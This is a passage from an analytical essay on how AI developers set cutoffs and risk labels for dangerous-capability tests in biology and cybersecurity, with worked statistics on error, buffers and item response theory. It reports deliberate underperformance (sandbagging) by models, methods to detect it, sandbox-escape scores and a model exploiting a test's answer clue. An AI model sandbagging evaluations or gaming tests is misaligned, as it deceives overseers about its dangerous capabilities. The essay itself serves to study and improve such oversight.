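| Average distance from the cutoffs | | 4.5 points above | 2.4 points below |

Both models are above two cutoffs and below two. A rule requiring three crossings would have left them out of the High tier, and a rule requiring two would have included all three models. OpenAI has not committed to either rule. Its practice better fits the principle of treating a capable model as High unless the evidence rules that out. The company reasoned this way about an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the High safeguards anyway.

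Crossing one of OpenAI's indicative thresholds removes a reason for withholding the label, but the Safety Advisory Group still has to weigh the remaining reasons. The thresholds are therefore weaker than a quantizer's boundaries, which determine the label a score receives, so an outsider who knows all four scores and all four cutoffs can't work out the label with certainty.

### What a count leaves out

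GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna cross the same number of cutoffs, but Sol is clearly the stronger model. On the tacit-knowledge test, Sol falls short of the cutoff by about half a question and Luna by more than six. On ProtocolQA, Luna is twice as far below the cutoff as Sol. The count leaves out these differences because it shows only whether a model crossed each cutoff.

How much information is lost by counting the tests on which a model crosses the cutoff depends on how close the model is to the cutoffs. Suppose four tests measure the same ability with independent, normally distributed errors of equal size. The average of the four scores keeps all their information about that ability. A count keeps only whether each score crossed its cutoff, so Cohen's formula for splitting a variable, h²/(p(1 − p)), applies again. Here p is the chance that the model crosses a cutoff, and h is the height of the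 normal curve at that cutoff.

When a model's true ability is exactly at the cutoffs, each yes-or-no result keeps 64% of the information about ability in a full score, so four results are worth about two and a half full scores. When its ability is two standard errors above the cutoffs, each result keeps only 13%, and all four are worth about half of one score. A count can therefore help decide whether a borderline model belongs in the tier, but it is almost useless for tracking models that have moved well past the boundary, as Astra has on the virology test.

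A count also gives every test the same weight. Suppose 90% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones pass test A, while 60% of dangerous models and 50% of harmless ones pass test B. If the two results are independent within each group, passing only A is 2.4 times as common among dangerous models as among harmless ones, and passing only B is 0.17 times as common. Either result gives a count of one, but the odds that a model is dangerous are 14 times as high if it passes only A as if it passes only B.

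This matters for Astra because two of its three crossings come from tests that OpenAI believes are saturated or nearly so, tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench, and is considering retiring. A test that nearly every new model passes can't separate one new model from another. All of those models may be dangerous, so saturation alone doesn't make a crossing false. But if OpenAI drops the two tests, Astra's record changes from three crossings out of four to one out of two, even though the model is the same.

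Averaging the scores would fix some of these problems but introduce others. A percentage point on the virology test isn't equivalent to one on a four-choice test, so the scores would first need a common scale, such as distance from the experts' average score divided by the spread of their scores. A strong result would also offset a weak one, which is reasonable if the tests measure the same skill but misleading if each measures a separate step that an attacker can't skip.

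Irregular, a security company that tests AI models for several developers, handles separate steps by listing combinations of abilities. Each way of carrying out an attack has its own set of minimum abilities, and a model poses the risk if it meets every minimum in at least one set. In the company's example, a model that can only write deceptive emails is no threat as an autonomous attacker of large corporate networks, but the risk changes dramatically if it also has some basic skill at exploiting flaws and moving between machines. If abilities were simply counted, this change would appear as a rise from one to three, the same as if the model had gained any other two skills.

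OpenAI's four biology tests overlap heavily because they all cover troubleshooting, so averaging their scores would be easier to defend than averaging across all five stages of making a weapon. The Safety Advisory Group can do better by considering the four scores together and taking each test's weaknesses into account.

### Cutoffs for the Critical label in biology

A model reaches the Critical threshold in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. One obstacle is biological design, which OpenAI tests with four prediction tasks that use relatively harmless stand-ins, such as a well-studied human protein and viruses that infect only bacteria.

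| What the model predicts | Cutoff | Where the cutoff came from | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a viral shell package | rank correlation of 0.600 | internal and external expert guidance | 0.528 | 0.529 |
| How mutations change the protein SHP2 | R² of 0.60 | internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter mammalian cells | composite score of 0.75 | internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts | 0.45 | 0.43 |
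| Which mutations appear as viruses and bacterial DNA evolve together | log-likelihood loss of 9.40 or less | a simple statistical baseline, internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts | 12.58 | 11.35 |

A rank correlation of 1 means the model puts all the variants in the right order, and an R² of 1 means it explains all the variation in the measurements. On the last task, lower scores are better because the loss is large when the model gave a low probability to mutations that later occurred. Astra's last two results come from a version of the model that OpenAI trained to be helpful without the usual refusals.

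These cutoffs are not based on human test-takers' scores. OpenAI describes setting a threshold as difficult for three of the four tasks and treats all four numbers as preliminary. Asking experts what score would worry them is, in principle, a more direct way to locate the point of danger than using a percentile, but the experts have to guess how predicting the effects of mutations in SHP2 relates to designing a pathogen, because nobody has measured that connection.

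The baseline behind the fourth cutoff predicts new mutations from the genes and positions where mutations have recurred in other runs of the experiment. Beating such a baseline shows that a model has learned more than a simple pattern, but not how much more it would need to learn to be dangerous. Similarly, a small open model trained on protein sequences scores 0.288 on the viral-shell task, which gives context for Astra's 0.528 but doesn't explain why the cutoff should be 0.600.

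Astra crossed none of the four cutoffs, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need the Critical label. That decision leaves open what a single crossing would mean. Counting crossings also hides changes in the scores. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra improved substantially on the SHP2 task, showed no change on the viral shell task and did worse on the evolution task. A later model with scores of 0.59, 0.59, 0.74 and 9.5 would also have a count of zero, so a panel that saw only the count would get no warning.

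OpenAI also reported, for the last time, on two older design tests whose cutoffs look much more definite. In one, the model has to pick which of five proteins binds to a target. OpenAI based the 30% cutoff on a survey of 20 experts and the judgement of its own specialists. Astra scored 0%, but testers found that some interim versions of the model had inferred from a software setting's name that each set contained exactly one correct answer. A model could have used that clue to raise its score without being any better at biology.

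In the other test, models designed DNA sequences, and the cutoff was beating a freely available design program 90% of the time. The test used another AI model's predictions as the answer key, so over time a high score might have reflected skill at copying that model's mistakes. Neither problem was related to where the cutoff was.

### A Critical label from a definition in words

Astra's cybersecurity label came from two conditions stated in words, either of which is enough. The first is that the model can, without human help, find flaws unknown to the software's makers and build working attacks on them ("zero-day" exploits). It must do this at every level of severity and in "many hardened real-world critical systems", where "hardened" means having extra defences against attack. The second is that it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on hardened targets when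 given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI ran automated tests, and Irregular ran its own. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which has the High label in cybersecurity.

| Test | Astra (Critical) | GPT-5.6 Sol (High) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in browser engines (SEC-bench Pro) | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| Reverse engineering, best of four attempts (SRE-Bench) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Breaking out of isolated software environments (Sandbox Bench) | 45.5% | 4.5% |
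| Attacking real software and hardware (Irregular's FrontierCyber) | 38% | 15% |

A cutoff between 79.1% and 85.4% on SEC-bench Pro, or between 4.5% and 45.5% on Sandbox Bench, would reproduce the two models' labels. Either cutoff would be fitted to two models whose labels were already known, and the width of the gap can't be used to determine the score at which the danger begins.

Another test, ExploitBench, shows how much a label based on a cutoff would have depended on the choice of questions. It contains 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets in turning each one into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, even with the least reasoning effort tested. On one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different, publicly known flaw and used it to take control. Because the model might have seen many of these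 flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 31.5% on that version, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol and zero for GPT-6 Luna. Astra would therefore have passed a 50% cutoff on the first version but not on the second.

The evidence closest to the written definition came from experiments on real targets. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code for a hardened browser and an operating-system kernel, along with some standard research tools, and asked it to compromise each one. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke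 into the operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, including successful attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but it solved none of the seven in the hardest class, and Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Together, the two sets of tests provide detailed evidence on a couple of hardened systems and broader evidence on less protected ones. Whether this counts as "many hardened real-world critical systems" is a matter of judgement, and people could reasonably disagree about the word "many". I expect turning the definition into a formula would raise the same question, because somebody would have to decide in advance how many systems are enough.

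OpenAI also assigned the label in stages. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It immediately tightened security, began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent and paused internal activities that did not meet the new requirements. Over the following weeks, it also delayed parts of the model's development and release. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that Astra met the threshold.

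In biology, the same inability to rule out a capability has been enough for OpenAI to apply the label itself. "High" in biology can therefore mean that OpenAI lacks the evidence to clear a model, while "Critical" in cybersecurity meant that it had found positive evidence of the ability. Readers cannot tell this difference from the labels alone.

OpenAI labeled the smaller models largely by comparing them with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the automated cyber tests, and GPT-6 Luna did worse, so the Safety Advisory Group recommended keeping both below Critical. OpenAI also skipped the Critical biology tests for Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four High tests. Comparing models saves effort and needs no cutoff, but any mistake in the earlier model's label carries over to the models compared with it.

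### Early warnings and overall arguments

OpenAI's cutoffs are meant to detect what a model may already be able to do. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds depend partly on forecasts, because the buffer below a Critical Capability Level must be large enough that models don't reach that level before the next full assessment. The right buffer size depends on how fast models are improving and how often the company checks them.

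A fixed alert threshold can trigger too late if models start improving faster, even when the test and the danger stay the same. Suppose the evidence links a Critical Capability Level to a score of 60% on some test, scores have been rising by four points a month, and full assessments are three months apart. A model could gain 12 points before the next assessment, so the alert threshold should be no higher than 48%. If better prompts or tools might add another five points, it should be no higher than 43%. If scores then start rising twice as fast, the three-month buffer grows from 12 points to 24, and the threshold has to fall to 31% unless the company tests more often.

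This arrangement creates a middle zone in which the company knows it has to examine the model more closely but has not yet decided on the label. OpenAI's 7 August announcement put Astra in a similar zone without using a preset number. Setting the alert in advance means the company doesn't have to rely on someone noticing the approaching problem.

Anthropic relies less on preset tests and builds an overall argument for each model from whatever evidence is available, such as the staff survey for Claude Opus 4.6. It can still make this kind of argument after losing a test, and can include evidence that nobody foresaw. Outsiders can also challenge individual steps, as METR did with the survey.

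The weakness is that the developer never has to change its mind, whatever the results. Someone who wants a model released can nearly always find another reason to release it. Choosing a cutoff before the results come in makes this harder, even if the developer only has to explain why the label should stay the same when a score crosses it.

In virology, for example, Anthropic compares its models with the average virologist's score of 22.1%, while OpenAI's cutoff is 31%, a score that roughly the top fifth of virologists achieved. A model that scored 27% would be above the experts in Anthropic's comparison but below OpenAI's cutoff. Today's leading models score well above both numbers, so the choice no longer affects them, but it would have mattered when models were first approaching expert level.

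### Reading a level from a difficulty curve

Irregular uses a difficulty curve to express a model's capability level as a single number, rather than counting passed tests. Evaluators run the model several times on each task to measure its success rate, which usually falls from near 100% on easy tasks towards zero on hard ones. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which that rate falls to a preset figure, such as 10%.

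Here are invented results for two models on tasks at five levels of difficulty.

| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 85% | 40% | 12% | 2% |
| Model B | 95% | 60% | 30% | 20% | 8% |

If we draw straight lines between the points, Model A's success rate falls to 10% at a difficulty of 4.2 and Model B's at 4.8, so B ranks as more capable. With a preset rate of 50%, the levels are 2.8 for A and 2.3 for B, so A ranks higher. Model A is more dependable on moderate tasks, while B succeeds more often on the hardest ones. Irregular accepts that a single number loses this kind of detail but argues that decision-makers often need one anyway.

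The right rate depends on how much a failed attempt sets an attacker back. A low rate is appropriate if attempts are easy to repeat, independent and unlikely to attract attention, because a 10% chance per attempt becomes a 65% chance of at least one success in ten. If each failure wastes a month of laboratory work or alerts the defenders, 50% may be closer to the level at which the model becomes useful. Astra's results on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks, show the difference between succeeding at least once and succeeding on a typical attempt. The model solved nine of the ten challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six of the ten at least once, with an average success rate of 27%.

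A difficulty level is less vulnerable to saturation than a percentage of correct answers, because evaluators can add harder tasks without changing where the existing ones sit on the scale. The evaluation still needs tasks hard enough to bring the model's success rate down to the preset rate. If the preset rate is below 40%, a model that succeeds 40% of the time at the highest difficulty has a level somewhere beyond the end of the scale.

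The curve gives the level but can't show what level is dangerous for a particular kind of attack. Irregular relies on threat modelling to decide that, and the decision sets the boundary between tiers. The method makes the decision easier to discuss because experts can relate a task's difficulty to a real attack, which they can't do with a score of 31%.

### When every model gets the same label

A correct label can still tell people very little if many models share it. OpenAI gave at least twelve High ratings in biology in the sixteen months from July 2025 to November 2026. ChatGPT agent received the rating in July 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* then gave it to the reasoning version of GPT-5. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave it to the Sol, Terra and Luna models, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* repeated it for new releases of Sol and Luna. The three GPT-6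 models received it in September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) gave it to two more models in November.

By the entropy formula, the biology label carries zero bits of information for the ten releases from July to November 2026, because all ten got the same label. In cybersecurity, three of the ten are Critical (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol) and the other seven are High, so the label carries 0.88 bits. The cybersecurity label separates the models for now, but it too will stop doing so if the next few releases are all Critical.

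If all twelve models need the High safeguards, labeling all twelve High in biology is correct, and the decision loss may be zero. But readers can't tell from twelve identical labels whether the risk is growing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from the biosecurity nonprofit that supplied the virology questions, found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biological ability. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted a slight fall on the High-level tests and a small net gain on the Critical-level ones. Both observations come from scores. The label would have been the same even if the model had improved a great deal, as long as it stayed below Critical.

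A capability label also doesn't reflect how well a model's safeguards work, which developers measure separately. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes safeguards that make the model refuse requests for help with weapons, along with tests of whether adversarial prompts can get around them. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have the same biology label, but OpenAI found that Sol refused 10.3% of one set of adversarial prompts about severe biological risks, while Astra refused 98.2%. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, and it leaves out the other defences that protect both models in normal use.

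SecureBio's most consequential finding about GPT-6.2 Astra led to a correction but left the model's biology label at High. With the outer layer of safeguards switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous DNA orders. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused them throughout.

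## How measurement error blurs a cutoff

GPT-6 Luna scored 2.2 percentage points above OpenAI's cutoff on TroubleshootingBench, or between three and four questions out of 156. A different set of questions might have put it below the cutoff, and so might a different group of experts, because their scores determine the cutoff. Better prompts or tools might have raised its score well above the cutoff.

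The choice of questions can push a score up or down, and a longer test reduces this effect. An error in the cutoff shifts the boundary for every model, and a longer test doesn't reduce it. Incomplete elicitation lowers scores, so it makes models look safer than they are.

### Error from a finite set of questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. A model's true rate is the share of the whole pool that it would answer correctly, and its score is an estimate of that rate. If the true rate is p and the test has n independent questions, each marked right or wrong, the standard error of the score is

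√( p(1 − p) / n ).

For a model with a true rate of 40% on the 156 questions of TroubleshootingBench, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 156), or 3.9 percentage points. The cutoff of 36.4% is 3.6 points, or 0.92 standard errors, below the true rate. Under a normal approximation, the model has about an 18% chance of scoring below the cutoff.

The real error is larger because the questions come in groups. Experts wrote up 52 laboratory protocols and set three questions on each. A model that answers one question on a protocol correctly is more likely to answer the other two correctly, so three questions on one protocol provide less evidence than three questions on separate protocols. If answers within a protocol have correlation ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 2ρ). The table compares independent questions (ρ = 0) with an assumed correlation of 0.3.

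| True rate | Chance of scoring above 36.4%, independent questions | Same chance, correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4% | 8% |
| 33% | 18% | 24% |
| 36.4% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 82% | 77% |
| 45% | 98% | 96% |

In the extreme case, where a model always gets all three questions on a protocol right or all three wrong, the test is only as precise as one with 52 independent questions. The standard error at 40% is then 6.8 points, and the chance of scoring below the cutoff is 30%. This correction varies a lot between tests. Miller found that allowing for the groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but added only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

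A score varies partly because the model answers the same question differently on different attempts, and partly because some questions suit it better than others. Running the same test several times averages out only the variation between attempts. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, four attempts per question halve the variance, and no number of attempts can remove more than two thirds of it. On 156 independent questions, the standard error would fall from 4.0 points to 2.8 with four attempts, but it would not fall below 2.3 however many attempts were made. Miller also warns against lowering the model's sampling temperature to make its answers less random, which in a similar example tripled the part of the variance that repeated attempts can't remove.

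Comparing a model with experts who answered the same questions reduces the error. An unusually hard set lowers everyone's score, so part of the effect cancels out, as long as the same questions are hard for both the model and the experts.

Short tests also need a different formula for the margin of error. The usual formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results are roughly normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test has 60, and Astra's refusal-adjusted score was 54 out of 60, or 90%. The usual formula gives a 95% interval from 82.4% to 97.6%, which excludes the cutoff of 80%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from 79.9% to 95.3% and just includes the cutoff.

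Software such as *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing models, makes these corrections easy to apply. An evaluator can also report how likely each label is, which is much more informative than the label alone. *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) uses six reference models to divide the scale into seven intervals and gives the probability that a new model belongs in each. Even with 20 questions, the most likely interval had a probability of at least 65%. If all true rates near GPT-6 Luna's score of 38.6% were equally plausible before testing, there would be about a 70% chance that its true rate is above the TroubleshootingBench cutoff.

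### A cutoff estimated from twelve experts

The cutoff on TroubleshootingBench is the 80th percentile of 12 scientists' scores, which estimates the 80th percentile among all such scientists. On average, 9.6 out of 12 randomly chosen scientists would score below the true 80th percentile, but the actual number varies from one group to the next.

Suppose OpenAI reported the range from the seventh-lowest score to the highest. This range misses the true 80th percentile if all 12 scientists score below that percentile, which has a probability of 0.8¹², or 6.9%, or if six or fewer do, which has a probability of 1.9%. The range contains the true percentile only about 91% of the time, although it covers half the group. Extending it down to the lowest score raises the probability to just 93%, so 12 experts are too few for a 95% interval between two of their scores. With the 36 virologists behind the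 virology cutoff, the range from the 24th-lowest score to the 34th-lowest contains the true percentile about 97% of the time.

The width of the range in percentage points depends on how much the experts differ. If their scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the estimated 80th percentile would be about 4 points. That is as large as the error in a model's score if the questions are independent, but the error in the cutoff is the same for every model. If the 12 scientists were unusually good, the cutoff would be too high for every model OpenAI compares with it, and testing more models would not reveal this.

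Errors in the experts' scores tend to raise a cutoff set at their 80th percentile. Suppose the experts' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each expert answers about thirty questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 8 points. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 8²), or 12.8 points. Their 80th percentile lies 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so it is about 2.4 points too high. A cutoff at the experts' average score, such as the 22.1% that Anthropic uses for virology, doesn't have this bias.

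### Incomplete elicitation and deliberate underperformance

A longer test can worsen the effect of an elicitation error. Suppose a model could answer 40% of the TroubleshootingBench pool correctly with the best tools, but the testers' tools reduce this to 35%. With 156 independent questions, the model has a 64% chance of scoring below the cutoff. With 1,560 questions, the chance rises to 88%, because the longer test measures the wrong quantity more precisely. The margin of error would also shrink, so the result would look more trustworthy.

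The size of the shortfall depends on how hard other people will try to bring out a model's abilities. Google notes that they may put in much more effort than it does in testing, and concludes that its evaluations need to be conservative. It makes an exception for machine-learning research, because it doesn't expect any other group to work significantly harder at that than it does.

A model might also score low on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on some tests and concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert attempts by the model to do the same.

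One way to look for underperformance uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. A model with ability θ then has a probability of answering correctly of

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A model has a 50% chance of passing a question when its ability equals the question's difficulty. If it fails many easy questions but passes hard ones, its pattern of results is unlikely at any level of ability. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used such patterns to detect models that had been told to change their behaviour during a test. This check caught most of the selective changes but few of the uniform ones, because a model that changes its behaviour on every question looks like an ordinary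 model with a different ability. Comparing each model with earlier estimates of its ability caught most of the uniform changes. Together, the two checks detected 94–97% of the altered runs, with the pattern check set to flag 10% of ordinary models.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from tests of safe behaviour, not dangerous capability, and from models that were following instructions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to underperform, or one that varies its answers more cleverly, might be harder to detect. A completely new model also has no earlier estimate to compare against.

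### Estimating ability before assigning a label

Engineers face a similar problem when they compress speech recorded in a noisy room, because they want to reproduce the speech but have only the recording. R. L. Dobrushin and B. S. Tsybakov introduced this problem in 1962. *On Finite Blocklength Lossy Source Coding* (2023) credits the structure of the best solution to Jack Wolf and Jacob Ziv, who published in 1970. To minimize squared error, the engineer should first estimate the original speech as accurately as possible and then quantize the estimate as if it had no noise.

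Let S be a model's true rate and let m be the average value of S given all the evidence about the model. Let r be the representative value for its label. Then

E[(S − r)²] = E[(S − m)²] + E[(m − r)²].

This is the identity that Lloyd used for the mean of an interval, applied to the possible values of S given the evidence. The first term on the right is the error that remains even with all the evidence, and the choice of boundaries does not affect it. The second term is the ordinary quantization error for the estimates, which the Lloyd-Max quantizer minimizes, so estimating S first and then quantizing the estimate does not increase the minimum error.

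The order matters most when a model has taken several tests. In the earlier population, the average is 50%, the standard deviation is 15 points, and the boundary between the middle and top of three tiers is about 59%. Suppose a model scores 62% on a short test with a standard error of 8 points and 54% on a long test with a standard error of 4 points, and both tests measure the same ability with independent errors. Labelling the tests separately gives one "top" and one "middle", and the labels don't show that the long test is more reliable. The best estimate weights the two scores and the population average by the inverse of their variances. This gives 55.3%, which puts the model in the middle tier.

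Item response theory can produce such estimates when tests differ in difficulty. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes how evaluators can estimate the questions' difficulty and discrimination from earlier models' answers, then hold those values fixed to measure a new model. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated 12 commercial models' hazardous chemical and biological knowledge in this way, with a standard error for each.

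The standard error of an ability estimate depends on how closely the questions' difficulty matches the model's ability. A question with discrimination a that the model has probability P of answering correctly contributes a²P(1 − P) of information, which is greatest when P is 0.5. The standard error is about one divided by the square root of the total information. Suppose 156 independent questions all have a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty exactly at the cutoff. The standard error is 0.16 units of ability for a model at the cutoff and 0.38 for a model three units higher, which gets 95% of the questions right. An evaluator who mainly wants to know which side of a cutoff a model is on should therefore choose questions with difficulties near that cutoff.

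Scoring models by estimated ability instead of percentage correct can also change which ones are above the cutoff. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two models with the same share of correct answers can receive different ability estimates if they fail different questions, because questions with high discrimination count for more. A developer who switches from percentages to ability estimates therefore has to set the cutoff again.

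The method also needs answers from many models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 192, which is many for this field but few for educational testing. When they fitted one of their benchmarks using half of the models, the 25 questions that seemed most discriminating kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half. Adding assumptions about plausible values raised this to 68%. A developer with a private biology test and a dozen models would have far less data.

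Kostina and Verdú (2014), in *Nonasymptotic noisy lossy source coding*, stress that the split into two terms depends on squared error. With other losses, the engineer has to average the loss over the possible true values, given the evidence. Suppose two models both have an estimated rate of 33%, with standard errors of 2 and 6 points, and danger begins at 36.4%. The model with the smaller standard error has about a 4% chance of being dangerous, and the other has about a 29% chance. If safeguards are worthwhile above 20%, as in the earlier example, only the second model needs them. A single cutoff applied to the estimates would give both models the same label.

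### Deriving a buffer

A buffer is the distance between the score that triggers safeguards and the level at which danger begins. As before, safeguards are the cheaper choice when the chance of danger exceeds C/L, the cost of safeguards divided by the cost of releasing a dangerous model without them. Let T be the true rate at which danger begins and let e be the standard error. If the errors are normally distributed and all true rates near T were equally plausible before the test, the cutoff should be

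T − z × e,

where z is the point on the standard normal curve with a share C/L of the area above it. When a missed danger costs twice as much as safeguards, z is zero and there is no buffer. The table shows how the cutoff falls as the cost of a miss rises, assuming for illustration that danger begins at 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench. The larger standard error combines 5 points for grouped questions with 4 points for the experts' percentile, since √(5² + 4²) is 6.4.

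| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of safeguards | z | Cutoff with a standard error of 3.9 | Cutoff with a standard error of 6.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| 5 | 0.84 | 33.1% | 31.0% |
| 20 | 1.64 | 30.0% | 25.9% |
| 100 | 2.33 | 27.3% | 21.5% |

The cost ratio has to change a great deal to move the cutoff far. Raising it from 20 to 100 lowers the cutoff by less than five points, even with the larger error. People who disagree widely about how severe a catastrophe would be could therefore still roughly agree on a cutoff, as long as they agree on the size of the measurement error.

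As in the earlier alert-threshold example, a full buffer also allows for incomplete elicitation and for growth in scores before the next full test, which can come from better ways of using the same model or from updated versions of it. If these allowances are u and g points, the cutoff becomes

T − z × e − u − g.

If u is 3 points, scores rise by one point a month for six months, and the cost ratio is 20, the cutoff with the larger standard error is about 17%, less than half the level of concern. Many harmless models would score above that. Testing every two months instead of every six would raise the cutoff by four points. Doubling the number of protocols, or quadrupling the number of experts, would raise it by less than two points. More frequent testing is the best of these options in this example, provided it doesn't make each test worse.

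Both u and g are guesses, so e should include the uncertainty about them. The growth rate is especially hard to estimate. The online discussion *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a trend that Anthropic fitted to eight of its models, which gained about 13.6 points a year on the company's own capabilities index. That is 6.8 points in six months, but a developer would still have to convert it into points on a virology or hacking test. If progress ran at four times its usual rate, as the discussion's title suggests, a six-month allowance would last six weeks.

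### Buffers in practice at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, the computing power used in training adjusted for improvements in efficiency. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict precisely how large the buffer should be. The 2024 version instead called for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's results, along with a positive case that the model was far enough from each capability threshold.

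A buffer defined as a sixfold increase in compute covers about 2.6 doublings. If each doubling adds 3 points on a test, the buffer is worth about 8 points, and if each adds 6, it is worth about 16. The same factor gives different margins on different tests, and converting it to points assumes a smooth trend, which may not hold for an ability that appears suddenly. The number of points needed also depends on the measurement error, which is unrelated to compute. If a full assessment takes place after every fourfold increase, growth between assessments can use up most of the sixfold buffer, leaving only a factor of 1.5 for everything else.

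Compute and other measures of initial training also miss later improvements. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, raises this problem about a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base shared limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The loss doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve science problems and write code. Anthropic's 2024 rules covered later improvements separately, calling for a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements after training.

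The six-month interval replaced a three-month one, which Anthropic found made its teams prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. In the formula, the shorter interval had reduced g but may have increased e and u. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* accepted six months for now, but argued that relying on an old test and a buffer would become uncomfortable once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster. The commenter wrote that testing the final model before each release would be safer, but would delay releases and give companies a reason to rush the tests.

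A large buffer can make up for poor elicitation. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion of the same changes, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was still unlikely to take them across. This argument was reasonable in 2024, but it gets weaker as scores rise, even if the elicitation error stays the same size.

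*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises setting thresholds at roughly the level of "substantial" harm, which leaves a margin before harm becomes "severe". Its reasons include uncertain risk estimates and limited elicitation. This works for thresholds with no test score attached, but because the margin is defined only in words, nobody can check whether it is larger than the measurement error.

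Google DeepMind keeps a buffer but does not commit to a fixed size. If progress seems too fast for the buffer, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold. The first response corresponds to reducing g, and the second to lowering the cutoff to allow for g. The threshold can also move up, because the response may include updating it when a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that the model is still far from the Critical Capability Level and that the risk is acceptable.

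An adjustable buffer suits a field whose growth rate keeps changing, but it depends on the company noticing the change in time, which may be getting harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Faster progress increases g and poorer measurement increases e, so both are reasons to lower the cutoff.

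## Whether cutoffs should differ by model family or deployment

Anyone who uses a single cutoff assumes that a given score means the same thing for every model and matters equally wherever the model is used. Both assumptions can be wrong. Some model families refuse more questions than others, which lowers their scores, and the same score can matter more when a developer releases a model to the whole public than to fifty vetted testers.

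### Fitting a boundary to each family

Suppose the ten models from the earlier example come from two families. Family A's models scored 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18, and family B's scored 40, 44, 48, 70 and 74. If a regulator runs the least-squares method on each family separately, the boundary for family B is 58. In family A, boundaries of 13.5 and 14.5 are equally good. The total squared error is 50, compared with 1,020.8 for the pooled boundary of 34.6.

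But these labels are a poor basis for deciding which models need safeguards, because a model that scores 16 gets the upper label and one that scores 48 gets the lower. Suppose again that danger begins at 45, that applying safeguards to a model adds 1 to the loss, and that releasing a dangerous model without them adds 5. If the upper label triggers safeguards, the developer applies them to two or three harmless models in family A and releases the model at 48 without them. The extra loss is 6 or 7, compared with 2 for the pooled boundary, so it at least triples even though squared error falls by 95%.

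The drop in error also overstates how well separate fitting describes the models. Two families with two tiers each have four representative values in total. A single set of four tiers for all ten models produces the same four groups and the same error of 50, so the improvement comes entirely from having more groups. The single set also keeps the models in order of their scores.

### When equal scores mean unequal ability

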